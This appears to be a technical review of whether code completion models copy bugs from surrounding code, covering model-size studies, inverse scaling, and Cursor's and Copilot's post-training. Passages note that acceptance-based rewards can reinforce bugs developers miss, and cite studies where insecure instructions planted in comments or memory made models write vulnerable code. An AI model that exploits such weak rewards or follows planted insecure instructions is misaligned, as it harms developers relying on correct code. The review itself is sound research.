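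Another option is to repair the code first. Dinh and colleagues looked for the line containing the token whose probability fell furthest below that of the model's most likely token. InCoder's 6-billion-parameter model then rewrote that line before the completion model continued. This method found the buggy line about 82% of the time on buggy-HumanEval and 53% of the time on buggy-FixEval.

The repair raised the 2-billion-parameter CodeGen model's pass rate on buggy-HumanEval from 3.1% to 24.9%. The 16-billion-parameter model reached only 24.3% with the same repair, so the extra size brought no benefit there. The real mistakes in buggy-FixEval were harder to repair, and the smaller model's pass rate rose only from 4.3% to 7.2%. The repair step also damaged some correct code. When the preceding code in buggy-HumanEval was clean, it lowered the smaller model's pass rate from 54.9% to 49.6%.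 A tool with next edit suggestions faces the same trade-off, but it can let the developer decide whether to accept a repair.

### Do larger models repeat more old bugs?

Jesse and colleagues, Guo and colleagues, and Al-Kaswan and colleagues tested for memorised errors using prompts that stopped just before the known bug. Earlier lines may have contained other bugs, but none of the three groups compared them with a repaired version, so their results can't be used to calculate a correctness gap.

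Jesse and colleagues used 16,899 one-statement bugs from Java projects. They excluded fixes that also changed other code, because something like a leftover variable could have revealed the answer. They tested two Codex models and several sizes of the PolyCoder and CodeGen models. OpenAI hadn't published the sizes of the two Codex models, so the sizes given for them are other researchers' estimates.

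| Model | Wrote the old bug | Wrote the fix | Bugs per fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyCoder, 160 million | 20.3% | 9.7% | 2.10 |
| PolyCoder, 400 million | 21.7% | 11.0% | 1.98 |
| PolyCoder, 2.6 billion | 23.2% | 12.4% | 1.87 |
| CodeGen, 350 million | 21.9% | 11.3% | 1.94 |
| CodeGen, 2 billion | 24.3% | 16.3% | 1.49 |
| CodeGen, 6 billion | 24.7% | 17.4% | 1.42 |
| CodeGen, 16 billion | 25.4% | 19.5% | 1.30 |
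| Codex Cushman, about 12 billion | 22.3% | 10.8% | 2.06 |
| Codex Davinci, about 175 billion | 26.3% | 13.4% | 1.96 |

Within each family, larger models wrote more of the old bugs and more of the fixes, but the fixes increased faster. From the smallest CodeGen model to the largest, exact copies of old bugs rose by 16% and exact fixes by 72%. Larger models therefore repeat more known bugs but favour them less relative to fixes. The second finding is more useful to a developer, because the completions that matched neither version were mostly wrong too. Jesse and colleagues inspected samples of these by hand and judged about 90% of them incorrect.

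Size doesn't explain the differences between model families. Codex Davinci had a higher ratio of bugs to fixes than a CodeGen model with about a hundredth of its estimated parameters.

Al-Kaswan and colleagues tested newer models on the same 16,899 bugs. They used the 3-, 7- and 15-billion-parameter versions of StarCoder2, a family of open models, as well as Mellum and SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on more non-code text. They generated five completions per prompt and recorded whether any matched the bug or the fix.

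The preference for bugs over fixes differed very little among the three StarCoder2 sizes. Mellum behaved almost exactly like StarCoder2, while SmolLM3 matched both bugs and fixes less often. Al-Kaswan and colleagues concluded that more parameters alone may not overcome biases in the training data.

The size comparison could hide a trend because the models' training data differed. The two smaller StarCoder2 models were trained on 17 programming languages, and the largest on more than 600. All three were trained on Java, but it may have made up a smaller share of the largest model's training, which could have offset some of the benefit of its size. The comparison also covers a narrow range of sizes. In the older study, most of CodeGen's improvement came between 350 million and 2 billion parameters, below the smallest StarCoder2 model, so a nearly flat result from 3 to 15 billion is compatible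 with a trend over a wider range.

### Did the models memorise the bugs?

Al-Kaswan and colleagues searched The Stack v2, a public code collection, for the buggy and fixed versions in each pair. They found neither version for 67% of the pairs, both for 13%, only the fix for 14%, and only the bug for 7%. Their tool compares fingerprints of text sampled from the collection, so it can detect a known passage but not a paraphrase.

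For pairs where the collection had neither version, StarCoder2's 7-billion-parameter model gave the fix a higher average probability per token than the bug in 57% of cases, but it still wrote the bug more often than the fix. Al-Kaswan and colleagues attribute this mismatch to sampling, in which software draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities.

Length could be another reason. Fixes tend to be longer than the bugs they replace, and a model has to get every token right to match a line exactly. A longer line can be less likely to appear in full even if its tokens are more probable on average. Part of the apparent preference for bugs may therefore be a preference for short lines, and larger models might write more fixes relative to bugs simply because they are better at long exact matches.

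Guo and colleagues tested seven models on 546 bugs from Defects4J, a standard collection of Java bugs. The models each wrote an average of 151 correct lines and 149 buggy ones, a much-quoted ratio of about 1 to 1. The other 246 lines resembled neither the correct nor the buggy version.

They judged lines by their similarity to the old bug and its fix, without running any tests. A bug and its fix often differ by only a few characters, so a line that resembles both may be slightly closer to one almost by chance. That would pull the ratio towards 1 to 1. Among exact matches, the seven models together wrote the fix 495 times and the bug 415 times.

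Jesse and colleagues found the reverse, and differences between the models tested are not the only reason. Both studies included a CodeGen model with 350 million parameters, which wrote almost twice as many bugs as fixes in the earlier study but 30 exact fixes and 26 exact bugs in this one. The choice of bugs and the way of matching lines evidently affect the result greatly.

GPT-4o wrote the old bug exactly in 152 of its 546 completions, or 27.84%, and the exact fix in 151. The old bugs made up 82.61% of all the lines that Guo and colleagues classed as buggy for this model. The open models were much less likely to reproduce an old bug:

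- CodeLlama, 13 billion parameters: 7.7% of completions
- StarCoder2, 15 billion: 4.9%
- CodeGen, 350 million: 4.8%
- Gemma, 7 billion: 3.3%

The ranking doesn't follow model size, and the models come from different families with different training data. GPT-4o's high rate probably reflects memorisation of a famous benchmark. When Guo and colleagues repeated the test with newer bugs, from October 2021 to September 2023, GPT-4o's rate fell to 6.2% and Gemma's was 5.9%, so the large difference between them almost disappeared.

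Reasoning before answering did not remove the problem either. Guo and colleagues classed DeepSeek-R1's lines as correct in 35% of the original tasks and as buggy in 33%. The model exactly reproduced the old bug in 12%, less often than GPT-4o but more often than any of the open models listed above.

Models also did worse on these bug-prone lines than on ordinary lines from the same projects. GPT-4 wrote the exact correct line in 12% of the bug-prone tasks and 30% of the ordinary ones. These rates aren't directly comparable because the two sets of tasks use different lines. The bug-prone lines may be harder, since programmers got them wrong too.

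### What happens when a comment is wrong?

Jesse and colleagues also varied the quality of the context across model sizes, but with comments instead of code. They had another model write a comment describing the line to be completed, based on the fixed line in one version and the buggy line in the other. They placed the comment in the prompt just before the missing line.

They used prompts with no added comment as their own baseline. Compared with that baseline, the misleading comment reduced the number of fixes from every PolyCoder and CodeGen model, while both Codex models wrote over 60% more fixes. They concluded that the comment didn't mislead the large, well-trained Codex models.

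Comparing the two kinds of comment with each other gives a different result. Both prompts then have a comment, and they differ only in whether it describes the right code. The table shows how many of the 16,899 fixes each model wrote.

| Model | Accurate comment | Misleading comment | Difference | Share of fixes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyCoder, 160 million | 1,785 | 1,398 | 2.3 points | 22% |
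| PolyCoder, 400 million | 2,102 | 1,720 | 2.3 points | 18% |
| PolyCoder, 2.6 billion | 2,419 | 1,951 | 2.8 points | 19% |
| CodeGen, 350 million | 2,167 | 1,733 | 2.6 points | 20% |
| CodeGen, 2 billion | 2,885 | 2,336 | 3.2 points | 19% |
| CodeGen, 6 billion | 2,770 | 2,341 | 2.5 points | 15% |
| CodeGen, 16 billion | 3,215 | 2,738 | 2.8 points | 15% |
| Codex Cushman, about 12 billion | 4,162 | 2,968 | 7.1 points | 29% |
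| Codex Davinci, about 175 billion | 5,149 | 3,880 | 7.5 points | 25% |

Codex did better with any comment than with none, but it also depended most on the comment being right. Within each family, the difference hardly changed with size. The largest CodeGen model has about 46 times as many parameters as the smallest, but its difference was only 0.2 points larger, and the share of fixes lost fell from 20% to 15%.

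This is evidence against a strong effect of size, at least for misleading comments. Cushman was close in estimated size to the largest CodeGen model but lost over twice as many points, so something about how OpenAI trained Codex probably mattered more than its parameter count. The result may not carry over to flawed code, though, because a comment written from the buggy line describes the error directly, while a bug in a neighbouring function is only a hint.

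### Does insecure code make large models write more of it?

Security vulnerabilities are a useful test of context imitation because vulnerable code often works, so a model can repeat a vulnerability and still write code that passes every ordinary test.

*SoK* (2025) reviews security in AI coding tools and tests six large models: GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-235B. All are far more capable than Codex, although their developers have since released stronger models. The researchers used 200 short functions with known vulnerabilities of 75 types. They showed each model either the vulnerable version or the patched one, with the same instructions, and checked the code it wrote for vulnerabilities.

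The vulnerable examples raised the rate of vulnerabilities by only 1.0% to 5.5%, depending on the model, and none of the increases was statistically significant. Other instructions, including one that asked the models to mimic the pattern in the example, gave similar results. About 45% of the code was vulnerable to begin with, so the rate had plenty of room to rise.

If the Codex trend had continued with size and ability, models like these should show a clear effect. The researchers found none, but their evidence is weaker than it first appears. Across the six models, 287 vulnerabilities appeared after the vulnerable example but not the patched one, and about 187 appeared after the patched example but not the vulnerable one. The researchers call this symmetrical, although the ratio is about 3 to 2. Their statistical test also treats the two sets of results as unrelated, even though both came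 from the same 200 functions. A test that compared the results function by function might have detected a small effect.

The experiment also differs from inline completion because it tested general assistants that followed written instructions, and it showed them one example at a time instead of a whole file that repeats the same bad practice.

Models react much more strongly when the context tells them to write insecure code. *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory* (2026) reports that storing a user's preference for an insecure practice led to more vulnerabilities in all four AI systems and every programming language tested. In *Hidden in the Comments*, Munir, Quinzan and Roberts (2026) found that insecure instructions in code comments had a large effect, with no clear link to size among ten open models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. In both studies, the models were following a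 request, which is different from picking up a habit from code.

Larger models don't reliably write safer code, even without flawed context. *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (2025) compared models of different sizes within the same family on several security tests. On one test, the 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama produced the tested vulnerability in 12.8% of cases and the 34-billion-parameter version in 17.8%, contrary to the pattern on the other tests. A comparison of total vulnerabilities could therefore show larger models doing worse even if they copied nothing from the prompt.

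### Which results bear on the correctness gap?

Only Dinh and colleagues measured pass rates after clean and buggy code at several model sizes. The comment experiment is roughly equivalent, but it counted exact fixes instead of passed tests. Both experiments used old models, none of which is a current completion model. Mellum is the only model in these studies that a vendor built for its own completion tool, but Al-Kaswan and colleagues tested it for memorised bugs. Its gap in correctness between clean and buggy code is therefore still unknown, as are those of Zeta2 and Copilot's unified model.

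| Study | Model sizes | Type of error | Trend with size | Bearing on the correctness gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinh and colleagues | 350 million to 16 billion | Failure to work around a bug in the same function | Gap widens, relative loss falls slightly | Direct, but nearly all completions after buggy code fail |
| Jesse and colleagues, misleading comments | 160 million to about 175 billion | Missed fixes after a wrong description | Nearly flat within each family | Indirect, because the flaw is in a comment |
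| Jesse and colleagues, no added comments | 160 million to about 175 billion | Old bugs, memorised or easy to make | More bugs, but fewer per fix | None |
| Guo and colleagues | 350 million to 15 billion, plus larger models of unpublished size | Old bugs, memorised or easy to make | No clear trend across families | None |
| Al-Kaswan and colleagues | 3 to 15 billion | Old bugs, memorised or easy to make | Minimal difference | None |
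| *SoK* | Six large models | Vulnerabilities after a vulnerable example | Not tested | Indirect, with no significant effect in large models |
| Munir and colleagues | 3 to 13 billion | Vulnerabilities after insecure instructions | No clear trend | None |

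## Do larger models follow their context more, or their training?

Larger models do more of both. They are better at picking up patterns from the prompt, which makes them more likely to repeat an error, but they have also learned more about what correct code looks like, which makes repeating it less likely. Which effect is stronger depends on the error. In experiments since 2022, larger models were more easily swayed by long runs of wrong examples and by meaningless words, but less easily swayed by single false statements.

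### Two pulls on the next token

In the off-by-one example, `total_sales` has a stray `- 1`, and the model is about to write the same kind of loop in `total_refunds`. The flawed loop pulls the model towards writing `- 1` again. What it learned in training about loops that cover a whole list pulls it towards leaving the `- 1` out. A simple way to combine the two is to subtract one from the other:

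**log-odds of copying the error = pull of the context − pull of training**

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of copying divided by the chance of not copying. At 0 the chance of copying is 50%, at 1 it is about 73%, and at −1 it is about 27%.

The table applies this to three models, using invented numbers. For every bug, the pull of the context is 1 for the small model, 2 for the medium one and 3 for the large one. Only the pull of training differs between the rows.

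| Kind of bug | Pull of training (small, medium, large) | Small model copies it | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model recognises it | 2, 2, 2 | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| Recognition improves steadily with size | 2, 4, 6 | 27% | 12% | 5% |
| Only the large model recognises it | 2, 2, 5 | 27% | 50% | 12% |

Copying rises with model size in the top row, falls in the middle row, and rises and then falls in the bottom row, although the models imitate equally well in all three. An experiment that mixes different bugs averages such curves, so its trend can change direction when the mixture changes or when the experiment includes a larger model.

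The formula assumes that a model which recognises a bug will tend to avoid it. That needn't be true of a base model, because a bug it recognises is also a sign that more bugs will follow. A base model that is better at recognising bugs could therefore follow buggy context more closely.

### Inverse scaling and its reversals

"Inverse scaling" means that models get worse at a task as they get larger. McKenzie and colleagues collected examples through a public contest, which drew 99 submissions and awarded 11 prizes. They proposed four causes:

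- a strong prior, where the model repeats what it learned in training instead of following the prompt
- unwanted imitation of bad patterns in the training data
- a distractor task, which is easier than the real task and looks similar
- correct examples in the prompt that happen to suggest the wrong rule

They classify the Codex trend as unwanted imitation because larger models are better at learning that bugs tend to follow bugs, which is much the same reason Rohin Shah gave.

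When the prompt contradicts something learned in training, larger models can follow it less closely than smaller ones do. One of the prize-winning tasks redefines familiar symbols, for example by setting π to 462 and asking for its first digit. In every model family, the largest model did worse than the smallest at using the new meaning. Elsewhere in the same collection, larger models have nearly the opposite problem and follow the prompt too closely.

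In another strong-prior task, the model is instructed to repeat a sentence exactly, and the sentence contains a small mistake, such as "prios" for "priors". Larger models usually failed more often because they corrected the mistake. The contest counts this as a failure, but a developer would see it differently, because the larger models copied an error less often even when instructed to copy it.

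Some of these trends didn't hold in larger models. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the 11 tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had 540 billion parameters and used about five times the training computation of any model in the contest. Performance on six tasks fell and then recovered as the models grew. One task improved throughout, and four, including the redefined symbols, kept getting worse. They suggest, but didn't test, that medium-sized models learn to do the distractor task, while the largest can ignore it and do the real one.

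Only one prize-winning task, a logic puzzle that people often get wrong, shares the Codex trend's supposed cause. It was among the six that recovered, although the largest PaLM model still did worse on it than the smallest. GPT-4 later solved it almost perfectly. This is weak evidence that the Codex trend would also reverse, partly because the right answer to every question was "Yes", so a model that simply favoured one answer could score near 0% or 100%. McKenzie and colleagues thought that trends caused by unwanted imitation or a strong prior were harder to predict than the others.

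### Flipped labels and swapped functions

Two experiments from 2023 seem to contradict each other. In one, larger models followed wrong examples more readily, and in the other they stuck to their training despite the prompt.

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues gave models 16 examples from each of two categories, such as positive and negative film reviews, and then a new case to label. They flipped some or all of the example labels, for instance labelling positive reviews "negative". They scored answers against the true labels, so a model that perfectly followed the examples would score 0% when all the labels were flipped.

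Small models changed their answers little when the labels in their examples were flipped. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct examples to 22.5% with every label flipped, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The trend was similar across the model families tested, including Codex. Size wasn't the only factor, since the largest GPT-3 model, with about 175 billion parameters, fell only to the level of guessing.

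Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, tested models on Python code that swaps the names of two built-in functions:

```python
len, print = print, len

def print_len(x):
    "Print the length of x"
    ▌
```

After the first line, `print` measures length and `len` prints, so the correct body is `len(print(x))`. The researchers made 1,000 such tests from functions on GitHub and compared the probability of the correct body with that of the original body, which ignores the swap. Every model they tested this way gave the wrong body a higher probability in every test. This bias grew with model size in GPT-3 and OPT, two families of general language models. It hardly changed with size in CodeGen, a family trained for code and therefore closer to a completion model.

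These results are compatible. The same model, text-davinci-002, followed the flipped labels in one experiment and ignored the swapped names in the other, so the difference must lie in the prompts. The flipped-label prompt shows the new rule 32 times, and the model only has to continue the pattern. The swap prompt states the new rule once and never shows it in use. The model has to work out what follows from the rule, despite having been trained on a vast number of ordinary calls to `len`.

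Other results support this explanation. Wei, Kim and colleagues found four tasks on which performance steadily declined as PaLM grew, but adding one solved example to the prompt ended that pattern on all four. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) repeated the flipped-label test with newer models of 1 to 12 billion parameters. On sentiment tasks, one flipped example lowered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's accuracy by 5 to 10 points, and eight lowered it by more than 40. On one set of film reviews, its accuracy fell from 90.4% with no examples to 47.4% with eight.

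That model is about the size of Zeta2, so a small modern model can be quite susceptible to wrong examples. But 47.4% is about what guessing would give, so the examples stopped the model from reliably following the old rule without getting it to follow the reversed one.

For code completion, this suggests that a model should be much less likely to copy a bug that occurs once in the prompt than one that recurs in every function, and that larger models should respond more to the repetition.

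### Newer measurements of the two pulls

Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, come closest to measuring the effects of context and training separately. They put a sentence or a word before factual prompts such as "The capital of Germany is" and measured how much this raised a base model's score for a wrong answer taken from the added text. Each extra point multiplies the wrong answer's odds by about 2.7, relative to a word whose score the added text doesn't change. The table shows the smallest and largest models in the Cerebras-GPT family.

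| Added text | Example | 111 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | "The capital of Germany is Munich." | 9.69 | 2.30 |
| Related true statement | "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris." | 7.06 | 3.90 |
| Random word | "Calculator." | 0.82 | 1.97 |

As model size increased, the false statement's influence fell by about three-quarters, while the random word's more than doubled. Kukreja and colleagues suggest that larger models are better both at matching patterns and at filtering out content that conflicts with stored knowledge. A random word contains no claim that could conflict with that knowledge. But even in the largest model, the false statement had slightly more influence than the random word.

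The trends were similar in Pythia, a second family of base models. All the Pythia models trained on the same data, so the trends there can't be due to larger models getting more training data. The sizes tested include those of most completion models with published parameter counts. But the prompts were about facts, and no one has run the same measurement on buggy code.

*Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) reports that larger, longer-trained models tend to repeat themselves less, so the result for random words doesn't mean that larger models are more repetitive in general. The paper suggests that smaller models copy when they have little else to base a prediction on.

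Length of training may matter as well as model size. According to *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), Pythia models with 160 million to 1 billion parameters first developed a harmful tendency to copy a repeated name and only later in training learned to suppress it. Mellum was trained on far more text than Pythia, so it may suppress copying better than one would expect from its 4 billion parameters.

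The effect of model size can also depend on the task. *That's Deprecated!* (Bae, Churchwell and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on facts and on code. When the prompt contradicted a fact the model had learned, the larger models kept to their own answer more often. When the prompt stated that a function the model would normally use was deprecated, the two larger models avoided it more often than the smallest, but all three still used it most of the time.

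I suspect the difference comes from skill. To comply with a deprecation notice, a model has to find another way to write the program, which a very small model may be unable to do. Copying a bug doesn't take that skill, because the flawed line is already in the context. Results on how well models follow instructions in the prompt are therefore a poor guide to how error copying changes with model size.

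### Instruction-tuned and reasoning models

Instruction tuning (post-training on written requests and good answers) often makes models rely more on what they already know. With every label flipped, the base PaLM models' accuracy fell as low as 31%, but their instruction-tuned versions never did worse than guessing. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Wastl and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models with 1 to 30 billion parameters on almost 66,000 false claims in 19 styles, from hearsay to direct commands. Instruction-tuned models tended to accept the claims less than base models did, and larger models less than smaller ones.

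Whether a model accepts a false claim also depends on how the claim is presented. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) found that instruction tuning made models from three families much more likely to reject a short, unsupported falsehood, but they still accepted the falsehood when it came in a credible passage. A bug in an otherwise sensible file is more like the credible passage, because the surrounding code makes the bug look intentional.

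Other kinds of post-training can make models follow the prompt more closely again. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) describes training on examples with arbitrary labels in place of meaningful ones. This restored models' ability to follow flipped labels, which instruction tuning had weakened. Whether a model favors its context or its training thus depends on what the vendor trains for, and results from chat models don't transfer directly to completion models.

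Reasoning before answering can make a much larger difference. Miceli Barone, Belle and Payani (2025), in *Program Semantic Inequivalence Game with Large Language Models*, returned to the swapped Python functions and asked newer models to choose between the two versions. GPT-4o mini chose correctly in 1.65% of cases, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which was tested on a tenth of the test set, did so in 94.0%.

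Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, found a similar contrast by changing the rules of a small programming language. One version swapped the meanings of `+` and `-`, among other swaps. The prompt gave the full rules, and the model had to work out the result of a short program. Non-reasoning models with 14 to 70 billion parameters were right in 4% to 6% of cases, and the larger ones did no better.

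Asking these models to write out their steps didn't help with the swapped symbols. Under one version of the rules, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters wrote out its steps and solved 75% of programs with normal symbols, 56% with unfamiliar symbols and 3% with swapped ones. So it could often apply rules from the prompt, but rarely when they gave a familiar symbol a new meaning.

Among the reasoning models, GPT-5-mini solved 79% of the programs with swapped symbols and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 97% to 98%, but a 70-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek's reasoning model solved only 2%. Reasoning evidently helps only if the model is good enough at it. Inline completion seldom has time for reasoning, so the results for models that answer without reasoning first are more relevant.

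### A bug that the model cannot recognise

Suppose a shop has to charge 20% tax, but an existing function multiplies prices by 1.19. Nothing in the file shows that this is wrong. When the developer starts another function that needs the tax rate, any model that uses the context well will write 1.19 again.

Larger models should copy more here, because they are better at working out that the new function needs the same number and have no knowledge that contradicts it. The results for random words and flipped labels also suggest this. The increase may be small, since even a weak model can copy a number from a few lines above.

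Whether a model can recognise a bug depends partly on what else is in the prompt. If another file contains `TAX_RATE = 0.20`, a good model could detect the conflict. Large models can recognise many bugs that small ones can't, and for those bugs, copying could rise and then fall as model size increases, as in the bottom row of the invented table.

### A bug that the model can recognise

The stray `- 1` in `total_sales` is recognisable as a bug because the docstring says the function adds up every day's sales. The results for false statements and typing mistakes suggest that larger models should copy such a bug less often.

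But a model that knows enough to recognise an error may not use that knowledge while doing another task. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) placed contradictions in chains of reasoning. Instruction-tuned models almost never flagged them, even at 24 to 27 billion parameters, and seem to have completed the chain as if nothing were wrong. Reasoning models did better, but none was reliable. Similarly, in the tests of buggy code, a completion model usually continued a flawed function exactly as it had continued the correct one.

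Repetition could also reverse the trend. If one loop in a file has the stray `- 1` and ten don't, the context favours the correct version. If all eleven have it, the prompt resembles the flipped-label test, where larger models followed the prompt over their training more often. The Codex prompts were closer to the second case, since all three example functions contained bugs, though not the same one. So a growing correctness gap in that experiment doesn't rule out that larger models are better at ignoring a single recognisable bug.

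### A bad convention that the developer may want followed

A project might store amounts of money as decimal fractions, such as 19.99. This is poor practice because computers can't represent most such fractions exactly, and small rounding errors build up. A model may well have learned that whole numbers of cents are safer. But if it writes one new function that returns 1999 while the rest of the project uses 19.99, it introduces a far worse bug than the one it avoids. The completion should follow the project's convention, and any change to that convention should be made through a deliberate edit across the whole project.

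Even the swapped Python functions resemble real code, since some popular libraries redefine built-in names on purpose. A model that always followed its training would fail on such code, and also whenever a library changed after training ended.

*When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the library case with 270 real changes to Python libraries. Each prompt included a description of the change and the new documentation. For functions whose name, inputs or outputs had changed, DeepSeek-Coder adopted at least part of the change in 72% of cases with 1.3 billion parameters, 82% with 6.7 billion and 91% with 33 billion. Larger models in the other families usually adopted changes more often too. But when DeepSeek-Coder's code adopted the change, it ran successfully in 63%, 73% and 68% of cases at the three sizes, so following the context more often didn't always mean using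 it better.

Many conventions don't conflict with anything the model has learned. *Task Matters* (2025) found that contradictions between the prompt and a model's knowledge did not harm performance on tasks that didn't require that knowledge. Matching a project's naming style is probably similar, so a larger model should be better at it without writing less correct code.

A convention and a repeated bug can look identical. If every list in the sales project ends with a total for the month, `len(sales) - 1` is correct, and a model that removes the `- 1` will count all the sales twice. The only way to tell which it is is to check the data or ask the developer. A fair test of error copying therefore needs some tasks where following the surrounding code is right and others where it is wrong. If it had only the second kind, a model that ignores the project altogether could get the best score.

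## Does training on developer feedback and graded edits reduce error copying?

Post-training probably reduces the copying of errors that a developer or an automatic judge can spot, but nobody has published a test of the same completion model before and after such training. The evidence on model size comes mostly from base models, whereas Cursor Tab and Copilot's unified model have had further training that rewards some suggestions and penalises others. Cursor bases its rewards on what developers accept, which can reinforce a copied bug if it looks right. Copilot bases its rewards on fixed rules and a language model's judgement of each edit. Copilot's model can also rewrite existing code, so it can fix a bug that an ordinary completion would have to build on.

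### Cursor's reward for accepted suggestions

Reinforcement learning gives each of a model's outputs a score, called a reward, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Cursor used a policy gradient method, where the "policy" is the model's set of probabilities for each possible suggestion, including no suggestion. The model varies its suggestions at random, and training reinforces those with higher rewards.

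Jackson and colleagues explain the idea with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If developers accept a suggestion with probability *p*, then:

**expected reward = 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25**

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. The model therefore does best by showing only suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on possible jumps to other places in the code. Jackson and colleagues don't mention checking whether the code works.

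The method needs feedback on the current version of the model, so Cursor releases a new version to users at every step. Releasing it and collecting the data takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The model that became the default in September 2025 made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and developers accepted its suggestions at a 28% higher rate.

The table applies the simplified reward to the off-by-one example in the sales file, with invented acceptance rates.

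| Suggestion | Developers who miss the bug | Developers who notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Loop with the stray `- 1` | 60% accept, reward 0.35 | 10% accept, reward −0.15 |
| Correct loop | 55% accept, reward 0.30 | 70% accept, reward 0.45 |
| No suggestion | Reward 0 | Reward 0 |

If nobody notices the bug, training favours the flawed loop because it matches the function above. The correct loop gets more reward once about 8% of developers notice the bug. That threshold would rise to a quarter of all developers if the correct loop looked so out of place that only 40% of inattentive developers accepted it.

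Many developers don't check code suggestions closely. *Tab, Tab, Bug* (Lyu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 385 people, including 241 professional developers, about next edit suggestions. Only 12.3% said they explicitly checked the security of suggested code, and 32.0% said they only skimmed suggestions or rarely scrutinised them. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which developers often accepted a suggestion and put off checking it.

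When a model is trained on developer feedback, the reward may be settled before anyone finds a bug in the suggested code. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open re-creation of Cursor's method. The editor plugin reports an acceptance when the developer presses Tab, and a rejection if the developer does something else or 10 seconds pass. A bug that a test exposes an hour later has no effect on the reward.

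Measuring how much accepted code stays in the file is better, but it has a similar limit. GitHub first optimised Copilot for acceptance rate, then found that this could favour many short, simple suggestions, so it began to count the accepted characters that developers kept. For the unified model, Microsoft's teams counted the characters that remained 30 seconds and 5 minutes after acceptance. These counts reflect code that a developer deletes at once, but a loop that silently skips the last refund would usually still be in the file after 5 minutes. The teams used the counts to choose between models, not as a training reward.

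### How Copilot's training grades an edit

Copilot's unified model first trained on 17,454 examples, each pairing an editing situation with a target answer. According to *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, the target answer in 45% of them was to make no edit. A large reasoning model had filtered the examples using 14 criteria, including whether an edit was correct, necessary, and consistent with the developer's intent and recent changes.

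Reinforcement learning came next, using the same judge. In the first phase, the model produced eight answers for each situation, and each answer received a reward of either 1 or 0.

| Target answer | Model's answer | When the reward is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | No edit | Always |
| No edit | Any edit | Never |
| One or more edits | No edit | The judge scores the decision at least 0.5 out of 1 |
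| One or more edits | One or more edits | The answer passes the rule checks and the judge scores it at least 0.8 |

The rule checks reject edits that don't fit the file and edits that cause compile errors in code that compiled before. A loop with a stray `- 1` passes both checks, so only the judge can reject it. The judge has a good chance of doing so because it is a frontier reasoning model that doesn't have to keep up with a developer's typing, and it can compare the loop with the docstring. It couldn't catch a wrong tax rate copied from another function if nothing in the prompt gave the right one.

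Training works best on errors that the model makes only some of the time, so it may not correct a copied bug even when the judge can recognise it. Suppose six of eight answers contain the correct loop and two contain the copied bug. The average reward is 0.75, so measured against that average each correct answer scores +0.25 and each flawed one −0.75, and the model shifts towards the correct loop. But the teams excluded situations where the model almost always failed or almost always passed. If all eight answers copy the bug, the situation drops out of training whether the judge rejects them all or misses the bug every time.

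The judge's standards also depend partly on which suggestions developers accept. Microsoft's teams adjusted the judge's instructions over 24 rounds so that its verdicts agreed better with signals such as developers accepting or dismissing a suggestion. This reduced wrongful rejections by 8.4% but wrongful passes by only 1.1%, so the judge improved mainly at passing suggestions developers liked. If developers had accepted copied bugs in that data, the adjustment could have made the judge more likely to pass them.

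Another problem is that, under the second row of the table, a model automatically scores 0 for fixing a bug near the cursor when the target is no edit, because the judge never evaluates the fix. The quality filter should have removed many examples with an obvious, uncorrected bug, but probably not all those with subtle bugs.

GitHub rewarded its earlier completion model for code that compiled and used modern programming interfaces, which should discourage copying errors. It also rewarded the model for following the project's style and fitting the surrounding context, which could encourage copying them. To reward a matching naming style without also rewarding a matching bug, a judge must be able to tell them apart.

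Training made the unified model better at writing working code, but the test that showed its 28-point gain on multi-line gaps had no bugs planted in the surrounding code. If the model's pass rate after flawed context rose by less than 28 points, its correctness gap widened, even though it wrote more working code in both cases.

### Two copying failures in Copilot's training

Microsoft's teams found two kinds of unwanted repetition during training. Both involve a model continuing a pattern where it shouldn't, though neither is quite the error copying in the sales example.

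In the first, the model repeated an insertion in several places but put it on the wrong line. Suppose a developer adds a `password` field after `email` in one part of a form's code. The model would correctly suggest adding `password` elsewhere, but place it before `email` or one field too late, and then repeat the misplacement in its other edits.

Showing the model corrected examples didn't noticeably change this behaviour. The main judge didn't reliably flag it either, and the teams suspected that adding another rule to the 14 criteria would weaken its other judgements. They built a separate grader for this error, which could override the main judge and set the reward to 0. They also repeated the 355 corrected examples five times in the reinforcement learning data, and later fifty times. During the first training run with these changes, the share of correctly placed insertions rose from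 73.2% to 76.9%. The teams didn't test the grader and the repeated examples separately, so it isn't clear which helped more.

The other failure appeared when the teams added completion data, which raised the share of ghost text among the edits in the training mixture from about 32% to 66%. When it should have suggested nothing, the model sometimes copied verbatim the line just before the insertion point or a larger block of the code above it. The teams added a rule that made such edits invalid, so they earned no reward, and the model then did better on their duplication tests.

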